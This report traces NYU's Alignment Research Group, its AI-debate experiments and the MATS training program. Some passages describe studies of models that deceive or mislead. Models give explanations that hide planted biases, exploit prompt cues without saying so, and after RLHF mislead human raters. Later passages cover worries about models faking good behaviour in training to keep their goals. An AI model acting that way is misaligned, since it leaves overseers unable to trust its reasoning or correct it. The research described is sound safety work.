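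This experience informed his case for alignment. In the post on NYU's website that launched the new group, Bowman wrote that models had matched people on most of the benchmarks that researchers took seriously in 2018 or 2019. He thought academics often understated this progress, and that another decade of it could bring human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. He also worried about oversight. Training a current model to be truthful probably teaches it something like "try to tell the truth", but a model that better understands its own situation might learn to say whatever its developers believe, and they would have no easy way to notice.

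The group based its first projects on existing ideas rather than a new agenda. These were debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018, and related ideas for using AI systems to help people supervise AI systems. Bowman considered these among the best-vetted strategies for alignment, but noted that few people had tried them in experiments. His group knew how to run such experiments. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Bowman described its focus as benchmarking, data collection, human feedback and empirical analysis, rather than theory or model design.

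### Two years under Bowman

The Alignment Research Group started with about a dozen researchers, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation, provided part of the funding. Bowman had advertised it as a center inspired by CHAI but focused on experiments with language models. He had been on leave at Anthropic since the summer of 2022. According to an older version of his homepage, he kept advising research at NYU but accepted no new students. NYU's *Advising and Admissions* adds that he was also not taking new visitors or staff for the academic years 2023–24 and 2024–25, and refers applicants to other members of the group.

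Bowman writes on his current homepage that he led the group "during 2022-24" and works on AI safety at Anthropic, on long-term leave from NYU. But NYU (2026) still named him as a leader, with He He and Mengye Ren, when Microsoft gave the group $25,000 for safety research in July 2026. Bowman is probably the more reliable source on who supervises the work, and NYU on who holds the title.

The group therefore had about two years under Bowman's leadership, too short for anyone to start and finish a doctorate in it. Postdocs, research staff and doctoral students did its oversight work, and most of them had come to NYU for something else. Bowman's own focus has also shifted. MATS's *Sam Bowman* lists control, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), scheming and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave), but not scalable oversight.

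### Two experiments in which debate did not help

The group tested debate on reading comprehension. Its members had built QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Someone who has read the story can usually answer the questions, but someone who only skims it often can't. This difference imitates the gap in knowledge between an expert and an overseer.

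*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment, in which 14 hired writers argued for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, plus one to three quotations from the story. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

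Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because each writer ignored the other side. For their second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), they added rebuttals, picked the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining paid off for judges who were less than 60% sure, and a stricter scheme raised that threshold to 75%.

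| What the judge had after the rebuttals | Payment scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either scheme. The judges may not have needed the arguments, because they had the story and quotations pointing to the relevant lines. An argument could add little and might mislead them. This explanation is more likely than poor writing, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

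### The experiment in which it did

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let the judge read the story. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, as debaters and judges. Two debaters read the story and argued for opposite answers. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software verified. The judge could question the debaters, stated a probability for each answer and decided when to end the debate.

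The scoring rewarded judges for giving honest probabilities and stopping early. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.25, while one who continues twice and ends 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42. A judge who stops immediately at 50/50 scores −1.

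The researchers compared debate with a method they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person may reward a system for sounding right. They also repeated both methods with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in place of the human experts.

| Experts | Method | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average score |
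|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points with human experts (p = 0.04), but there was no significant difference with GPT-4. Only the judges of human debates scored better on average than they would have by answering 50/50 at the start.

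Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because it lied clumsily enough for judges to notice. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled experts make debate work better and consultancy work worse, the trend that would be needed to oversee future systems. In 52% of failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence that a better debater might have found.

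The trend is based on two skill levels, one human and one AI, and the researchers did not randomly assign sessions to methods. They began collecting data in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, by which time some participants had changed. They also acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would beat an honest opponent.

The result doesn't contradict the two earlier ones, because the comparison was different. Parrish's experiments tested whether arguments helped judges who could check the story, while Michael's tested whether judges who couldn't check it did better with two biased experts than with one. Neither design shows whether verified quotations alone would have been enough for a judge without the story. Parrish's first experiment raises that possibility, because the quotations accounted for all of the improvement.

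### Ethan Perez and more persuasive debaters

Ethan Perez was a joint first author of the single-turn experiment while at NYU. His doctoral advisers appear to have been Kyunghyun Cho, who leads NYU's language group jointly with Bowman and others, and Douwe Kiela. He collaborated with Bowman but apparently was not his student. Perez also led the Inverse Scaling Prize, which began as an NYU project. The contest sought tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and none of the entries won first prize.

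After moving to Anthropic, Perez returned to debate research as a mentor, mainly through MATS. He was the senior author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with Akbir Khan, a doctoral student at University College London, as first author and Bowman as a coauthor. Like Michael's experiment, the study used QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge, but all its debaters were language models. Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by having each one write many candidate arguments and keep the one a model judge rated most convincing.

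Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. Weaker models acting as judges got 76%, compared with 48%. More persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often. This supports the trend that Michael and colleagues had inferred from GPT-4's weakness, and it comes from a single study that varied the debaters' skill directly.

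The judges in the 60% and 48% baselines had no information about the story, so the gains look larger than they would in many real uses. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Part of that advantage therefore comes from giving the judge evidence.

By then, debate had passed from OpenAI's researchers to NYU, and then through Perez to trainees who had never studied there. None of these steps was from a doctoral adviser to a student.

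### Debate after 2023

At NYU, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained debaters instead of only prompting them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model argued both sides and learned from which side won. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge reads arguments from one consultant. Ensembled consultancy averages the verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer. In double consultancy, one judge reads arguments from both consultants, who never see each other's arguments.

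| Questions | Debate | Double consultancy | Ensembled consultancy | Single consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82.5% | 82.2% | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| Hard | 65.7% | 62.0% | 59.3% | 56.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions, but it beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and little from the sides answering each other. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates.

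Elasky and colleagues reached a similar result in a setting where no information is hidden. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Their version of consultancy has no critic, and the first model defends its own answer. They argue that earlier studies made consultancy artificially weak by forcing the expert to defend answers it would not have given.

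Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Debate improved judgments in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. The improvement came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the others, the judge treated the objections as testimony and did much less checking. They call this explanation a hypothesis, because five pairs can't establish a general rule.

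Removing the rebuttals from their debates made no measurable difference. Together with the NYU result, this is evidence against the suspicion that led Parrish and colleagues to add rebuttals. The finding may not hold for people, though. In a quarter of the human debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the judges had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other.

Researchers now study whether a model can stand in for a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51.25% before and 48.75% after. The effect of debate on AI judges varied by model. In runs without one of the study's controls, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26%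 to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). If people and models respond to debate differently, the many recent experiments with AI judges are weaker evidence about human oversight than their results suggest.

Debate also depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tests a related idea on subjective questions, which have no correct answer. The researchers first measured what each model believed. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, which is encouraging. But comparisons of argument quality favoured arguments that went against the model's beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. Given a choice, models tended to defend the position that suited the judge over their earlier one. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second had a significant advantage.

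### GPQA

Science fiction stories are a limited test, since the expert's only advantage is having read them. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has questions that require expertise. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who hold or are pursuing doctorates in the relevant field get 65% right, or 74% after leaving out questions they later recognized as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field get 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even with web access and more than 30 minutes per question on average.

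Rein and colleagues wanted this gap for oversight experiments, in which non-experts would try to match the experts' accuracy with help from an AI system they can't fully trust. But most researchers have used GPQA to compare models. Its hardest 198 questions, called the Diamond set, became a standard test for frontier models. GPT-4 scored 39% on them when the benchmark appeared. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues counted graduate-level science among the tasks frontier models succeed at, and picked harder problems in code and logic for their own experiments.

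GPQA may be the group's most widely used product, but it does little to spread the group's agenda, because people can test new models on it without any interest in oversight.

### Reasoning that does not match behaviour

The launch post also raised the question of how far a model's stated reasoning can diverge from its behaviour. Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Perez and Bowman studied this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They asked models to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice questions, but planted a bias in the prompt. In one version, the correct answer in every worked example was option A. The models then chose option A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern, so an overseer who read only the explanations would not have learned why the model chose its answer. Across 13 tasks, the planted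 biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

Former group members have continued to study this question in newer models. Bowman and Perez co-authored *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic study whose title echoes the earlier paper's. He He had co-advised its first author, Yanda Chen. The study inserted hints into questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, although both models were trained to reason at length before answering.

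Turpin, Michael and others tried a remedy in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They first trained a model to admit when a cue in the prompt had influenced it, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following misleading cues. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a cue without saying so, compared with 88% for a model that had not received the first training. The training did not stop the model from exploiting cues, but it made the behavior easier for an overseer to see.

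### Ten former members

People who worked on the oversight papers are measured against the scalable oversight agenda, including the study of stated reasoning, while Alex Warstadt is measured against the group's earlier work on language. The table covers people who studied under Bowman or worked on the group's papers. It leaves out Perez and is not a full list of members.

| Former member | Role at NYU | Latest known work | Outcome |
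|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Turpin | Researcher; first author on unfaithful reasoning | Training models to admit what influenced them (2025) | Continued |
| Shi Feng | Postdoc with Bowman and He | Assistant professor, George Washington University | Possibly continued |
| Alicia Parrish | Doctorate in linguistics, 2022; first author of both early debate papers | Google; whose ratings to use when judging whether AI output is safe | Adapted |
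| Julian Michael | Research scientist; debate with human judges | AI safety, evaluation and alignment, Meta | Moved within safety |
| David Rein | Researcher; debate and GPQA | METR; tests of AI on software tasks (2025) | Moved within safety |
| Alex Warstadt | Doctorate in linguistics; tests of models' grammar | Models that learn from a human-sized amount of text (2025) | Continued the language agenda |
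| Jackson Petty | Linguistics researcher; worked on the debate experiments | How training on code affects language models (2025) | Left |
| Julien Dirani | Doctorate in psychology, 2024; worked on the debate experiments | Fellowship on the foundations of language, Carnegie Mellon | Left |
| Richard Yuanzhe Pang | Doctorate with He and Cho, 2024; first author of QuALITY | Research scientist, Meta | Unclear |
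| Nikita Nangia | Doctorate with Bowman; both early debate papers | Not known | Unclear |

Only Turpin clearly continued the oversight agenda. Feng possibly did too, since his postdoctoral work was on how people misjudge AI output, but his post alone does not settle it. Michael is a borderline case. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Julian Michael* describes him as especially interested in debate as a way to train and evaluate AI, and his homepage still does. But his jobs since NYU, first as head of Scale AI's safety laboratory and now at Meta, cover safety evaluation more broadly. He counts as having moved away from the agenda because recent main work is stronger evidence than an interest.

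The two who left had hardly taken up the agenda. Dirani was a psychologist and Petty a linguist, and both helped with debates while doing their doctoral research on other topics. The group was built to include such people. Bowman wrote in the launch post that university labs are mostly names for clusters of people in existing departments, and NYU Alignment Research Group describes close overlap with the linguistics department and several machine learning groups.

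The four people who most clearly came for alignment (Turpin, Feng, Michael and Rein) have mostly stayed in AI safety. Those whose main training was in language have mostly stayed with language or taken jobs whose subject is unclear. We would expect this pattern if students' interests were already set when they joined. Parrish is the exception, and so the best evidence that the group changed anyone's direction. She took a doctorate in linguistics, ran the group's first debate experiments, and then moved to a related problem. She had already studied when human judges go wrong in two experiments, and one of her later papers, listed in *Alicia Parrish*, finds that giving weight to raters from minority groups catches more safety problems without reducing overall precision.

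### Steinhardt's and Krueger's groups

In the launch post, Bowman recommended Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, among other places, for empirical work on language models. Steinhardt's students pursued different agendas. Dan Hendrycks, who is also on CHAI's alumni list, did his doctorate on robustness and measurement with Steinhardt and Dawn Song. Collin Burns went from Steinhardt's group to OpenAI, where he led early work on supervising strong models with weaker ones. Alexander Wei studied why attacks get past the safety training of chatbots, then left safety research to work on reasoning models at OpenAI.

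They shared a view of the problem. *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer*, by Ruiqi Zhong, whom Steinhardt advised with Dan Klein, divides alignment into specification and oversight. Specification is deciding what an AI system should optimize when users' wishes are subjective and vary with the situation. Oversight is evaluating systems reliably when they outperform individual developers. Hendrycks's, Burns's and Wei's topics all fit one category or the other. So do assistance games and debate, so a shared view this general can't distinguish one group's students from another's.

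The NYU and Berkeley groups also collaborated on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), whose authors include Zhong, Khan, Perez, Steinhardt, Bowman, He and Feng. The study tested the fear behind Michael's consultancy experiment, that training a system on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to sound right. After RLHF, models were no better at the tasks, but people approved their wrong answers 24.1% more often on QuALITY questions and 18.3% more often on programming problems. The study came from more than one lineage, since Zhong learned from Steinhardt, Feng from Bowman and He, and Khan from Perez among others.

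David Krueger's students, first at the University of Cambridge and then in Montreal, have also worked on a range of problems. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and others worked with him on *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still playing skilfully but pursuing the wrong goal. Usman Anwar, another student, led *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. The list is so broad that a student could pursue almost any agenda in the field and still work on something Krueger considers important.

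Of the three groups, NYU's came closest to having a shared agenda, partly because its experiments required people to work together, whereas a student who trains a model or writes a benchmark can work largely alone. Each debate needed two debaters and a judge who hadn't read the story, so 19 people, six of them from the research team, took part in debates about science fiction stories from February to August 2023. Once the debates were over and Bowman was at Anthropic, the members had little reason to keep working on the same project.

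## SERI and MATS: how the program works and where its alumni went

Three members of the NYU group, Julian Michael, David Rein and Shi Feng, took on trainees of their own in the winter of 2023–24 through MATS, which found the applicants and provided offices and housing. According to MATS, 23 mentors worked with 63 trainees that winter. The program had one mentor two years earlier.

### From one mentor to about a hundred

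The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, started the program as a trial in autumn 2021. Six weeks later, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) announced it as "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". Because Hubinger was the only mentor, the program could pass on only his research agenda.

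Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for this first round, to fund two months of supervised student research. The money went through a partner non-profit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Support rose to $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, and to $2,047,268 for the third.

As the budget grew, scholars could choose from more agendas. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Z, 2022) listed six mentors for the second round, and SERI listed 17 for the third, including Dan Hendrycks, by then a CHAI alumnus. Ryan Kidd, who had done independent alignment research for SERI, co-founded MATS as a separate organization and now runs it. MATS incorporated as a US non-profit in summer 2024, according to *Sunishchal Dev*, its profile of an alumnus from that summer's cohort.

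| Cohort | Trainees | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 (trial) | – | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | – | 6 when applications opened |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | 17 when applications opened |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 108 accepted a place | about 100 |

The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of trainees, partly because several mentors may now share a stream. Many recent trainees therefore work on a team's agenda rather than one mentor's.

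The program also moved away from theory. Its second name, "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", listed theory as one subject among others, and its current name, "Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security", leaves it out. Of the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026, 107 had applied to the empirical track and 36 to the theory track, including some who applied to both.

### Who chooses the mentors

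Until 2024, MATS's executives chose the mentors themselves. They considered how much a mentor's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether the mentor could easily find students elsewhere. They aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" and worried about accidentally steering the whole field, since they took about 60 trainees when they estimated the field had about 500 technical researchers. In winter 2023–24, 52% of trainees' presentations featured interpretability. MATS decided to reduce interpretability's share and appoint an advisory board.

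For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for 223 trainees in total, but MATS expected to take only 80. Twelve advisors rated the applicants from 1 to 10, and most applicants received ratings from at least four of them. MATS generally accepted those with an average of 7 or more and picked some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, who select trainees, who often select their own projects. MATS initially kept the advisors' names private but later published ten of the twelve, including Ethan Perez and two CHAI alumni, Adam Gleave and Lawrence Chan.

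| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (including agent foundations and value learning) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, though its seven mentors each received more trainees than most other mentors. MATS therefore largely determines how trainees are divided among agendas before anyone applies. If more alumni of this cohort now work on control than on interpretability, one reason is the number of places in each, regardless of what the trainees learned.

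### Joining a stream and staying in it

Before 2026, people applied to particular mentors and answered questions those mentors had set. In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied and 15% got in. Individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Mentors chose whom to accept, but MATS decided how many places each mentor could fill because it was short of money.

MATS justified this by pointing to mentors' limited time. 95% of the mentors it surveyed said an additional trainee would have slowed their own projects, which gives them good reason to prefer people who can already do their kind of work. Many trainees had also committed to alignment before they arrived. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% said alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one.

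Applicants can read about a stream's agenda before choosing that stream. *Transluce*, the MATS page for Jacob Steinhardt's stream, describes AI-backed tools for testing and interpreting AI agents, and lists sample projects and over two hours of individual meetings a week. Trainees usually settle their project's scope with the mentor in the first weeks, then write a research plan and present the results at the end. A MATS research manager checks in weekly and reports to the mentor.

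The mentor's endorsement counts again when trainees apply for the extension. Trainees in early 2024 also needed outside funding. According to MATS, 50 of them applied and 36 were accepted. MATS now funds the extension itself and accepts roughly 80% of applicants, according to its *Summer 2022* cohort page, which it has since updated.

Mentors were less involved during the early 2024 extension, and MATS expected more independence. Sara Price, a trainee, valued the extension because it was less structured and left more time to work with people from other streams. Trainees enter the extension with their mentor's approval, but the mentor has the least influence during this phase. Much of the published work comes from the extension, so these papers may already reflect a trainee's own direction.

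### Central review in summer 2026

In summer 2026, MATS introduced a central review of applications before they reached mentors. Detailed figures come from an unsigned website, generated on 10 May 2026, that analyses MATS's applications, mentors' ratings and alumni survey in order to plan the next round. The site is almost certainly the work of MATS (2026) or someone working for it, since it uses "we" for MATS and mentions that "Sanyu" re-scored old applications. Sanyu Rajakumar manages the application process, according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*.

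The applicant analysis on the MATS site needs careful reading. Notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI assistant did much of the analysis, and the written conclusions do not always match the data. For instance, applications are said to explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the figure listed for one cohort is 34%. The tables are more reliable but also have problems. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 804 people who reached the streams, while another page on the site counts 1,059.

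| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | A language model, against a minimum standard |
| Reached the streams | 804 | Mainly a central score |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | Mentors |
| Received an offer | 126 | Mentors' rankings and the number of places |

The largest cut removed 1,187 people before mentors reviewed anyone for their streams. Language models graded the applications. For the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the total score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was only related to the streams they wanted, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

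Suppose an applicant scores 80 out of 100 for research, 70 for technical execution and 60 for soft skills (these scores are invented). If her experience is directly relevant, her total is 0.50 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.15 × 60 = 73.5. If it is distant, her research score drops to 48 and her total to 57.5. Even a perfect technical score would recover only 10.5 of the 16 lost points. The rule favours people who already work on something close to the mentor's subject. If they continue the agenda afterwards, the program may have had little influence on that choice.

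The central score could also weaken the match between applicants and mentors, because mentors in different agendas look for different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates that, with other scores equal, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. For control and oversight streams, the factor was only about 1.2. Mathematics makes up just 7% of the central score, so the filter may remove people whom interpretability mentors would have wanted. The estimates come only from applicants who reached the streams, and interpretability streams ranked only 41 of their applicants.

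Mentors still used their own judgment on the applicants they saw. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with the order in which 25 streams ranked their preferred applicants. The median correlation was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Roger Grosse's stream had a correlation of 0.88 and the Alignment Research Center's had −0.52, but they ranked only eight and six people respectively. A low correlation is unsurprising among applicants who had already passed the same filter.

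Of the 108 people who accepted a place, 40 (37%) joined their first-choice stream and 26 joined their second or third choice, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list. Without the same figures for earlier cohorts, it is impossible to tell whether central review improved the match. If the 24 who joined a lower-ranked stream keep their mentor's agenda as often as people who got their first choice, that would point towards training as the reason, since they were less keen on the agenda to begin with.

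The 63 waitlisted applicants whom a stream had ranked would make an even better comparison group, since they narrowly missed a place. MATS encourages people to reapply, so some will get into a later cohort, which will make the comparison less clean.

MATS still has a central application stage, and applicants to the empirical track for the January 2027 cohort were assessed on research taste and technical skill before they chose streams. According to MATS, mentors then rank the applicants, and a final matching uses both sides' preferences. Under the older system, applicants had to answer a mentor's questions from the start. The new order may bring in more generally strong researchers who choose an agenda late, which would make it easier to see how a mentor influenced them.

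### Where alumni say they work

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 cohort, it said about 80% of alumni were working in the field. It now gives 75%, counting alumni from before 2026. The drop could as easily reflect a different way of counting as a real change.

In an earlier survey in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, 78% in total. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey data aren't enough to narrow it.

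MATS's follow-up of the early 2024 extension was less encouraging. Five months after the program, MATS had information on 18 of the 36 trainees, of whom eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some related work and three had no job. Independent research was the most common outcome, at 33%, and another 22% were doing doctorates. Almost all of those surveyed near the end had hoped to join an existing safety organization, but MATS found no one who had planned to join a frontier laboratory and then did so. One person took a technical job outside safety at a laboratory. Some trainees may have changed subject only because they could not get hired to work on their mentor's.

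The most recent survey, from late 2025, had 123 respondents, of whom the analysis covers 106. MATS warns that alumni chose whether to take part and that the engaged and successful are overrepresented. In the written summary, connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" of benefits, ahead of skills. The table on the same page contradicts this:

| Benefit named by alumni | Respondents |
|---|---|
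| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first in the table and connections third. The summary would be right only if résumé, connections and references were added together, but that could count the same people more than once. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats the claim without the numbers. If the table is right, it is modest evidence that alumni feel they learned something, but skills can be useful on any research agenda.

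The employment figures are harder to accept. The percentages for each cohort imply that about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organization and about 81% at a frontier laboratory. A laboratory's safety team might count as both, but the summary gives a figure of only 50–80% or more for safety organizations. All four respondents from the early 2024 extension are listed in both columns, although the earlier follow-up of 18 people from that group found only one at a laboratory. They may have changed jobs since, or the four who replied may be unusual, but the laboratory column is too doubtful to use. About a third of respondents came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so some had barely finished the program.

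### Working on safety or on the mentor's agenda

None of these figures shows whether alumni kept their mentor's agenda. The 2024 survey, for example, puts everyone working "on AI alignment/control" in one category, so it would not distinguish someone who learned interpretability and stayed with it from someone who left it for control.

The limited evidence on trainees' research agendas comes from remarks and self-assessments. In winter 2023–24, trainees reported that lack of experience with a specific alignment agenda had become much less of an obstacle to their careers, which suggests that they learned one, though they may not have used it afterwards. In answers MATS published from its 2024 survey, one doctoral student at Imperial College was trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project, and another at Oxford was continuing research begun in the program. A third was about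 to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Others were working on US government policy or considering a move into governance, and one was a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment. MATS selected these answers, so they can't show how common each path was.

Trainees' preferences don't settle the question either. In the comments on MATS's retrospective of that winter, a critic quoted an anecdotal report that trainees liked the idea of jobs at government AI safety institutes or evaluation organizations but preferred to continue their current research agendas. The critic replied that a cohort's interests depend on the program and how it selects people. On that view, the mentors MATS accepted attracted people who already wanted to do those mentors' kind of research.

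## Five MATS mentors and what their trainees did next

Following individual trainees partly answers the question that MATS's surveys leave open. The five mentors here teach very different kinds of research. John Wentworth works on the mathematics of agents, Evan Hubinger on AI systems that might deceive their developers, Alex Turner on steering models through their internal activations, Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, and Owain Evans on how language models generalise from their training.

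This section covers Hubinger instead of Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, because the alumni profiles in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* include four of his trainees and none of hers. The profiles include none of Evans's trainees either, but the section covers him because his agenda has reached researchers who trained under other mentors.

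### Wentworth and Kosoy: theories of agents

Wentworth works on agent foundations and asks whether very different minds would arrive at the same concepts. A gas contains trillions of molecules, but only a few facts about it, such as its temperature and pressure, matter to someone across the room. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world works this way, so any capable learner will end up with roughly the same short summaries, which he calls natural abstractions. If he is right, a neural network that has learned about the world contains something close to the human concept of a tree or a person, and researchers could find that concept and direct an AI system at it. This approach could fail if the conjecture is wrong, because the network may then have no matching concept to find.

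Kosoy wants proofs that a learning agent will behave well, similar to the guarantees learning theory gives for simpler algorithms. The usual proofs assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. An agent in the real world can't rely on this, because the world contains people and machines as complicated as the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case across the set. Suppose a bet pays 10 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 30% and 70%. An agent that averages over the possibilities values the bet at 5, while an infra-Bayesian agent values it at 3 and would prefer a certain payment of 4.

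### Hubinger: models that deceive

Hubinger mentored trainees in summer 2022 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical alignment research, and later moved to Anthropic. He worries that a model could learn goals of its own, then behave well in training and pass its developers' tests because it understands that bad behaviour would lead them to change those goals.

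One of his 2022 trainees, Johannes Treutlein, worked with him on *Conditioning Predictive Models*. The paper is about whether a language model could be both useful and safe if it only predicted text and pursued no goals. A user might ask it to continue a document that a skilled alignment researcher will write some years from now. One danger is that the model may predict that an AI system will be writing such documents by then, and so imitate that system, including any deception.

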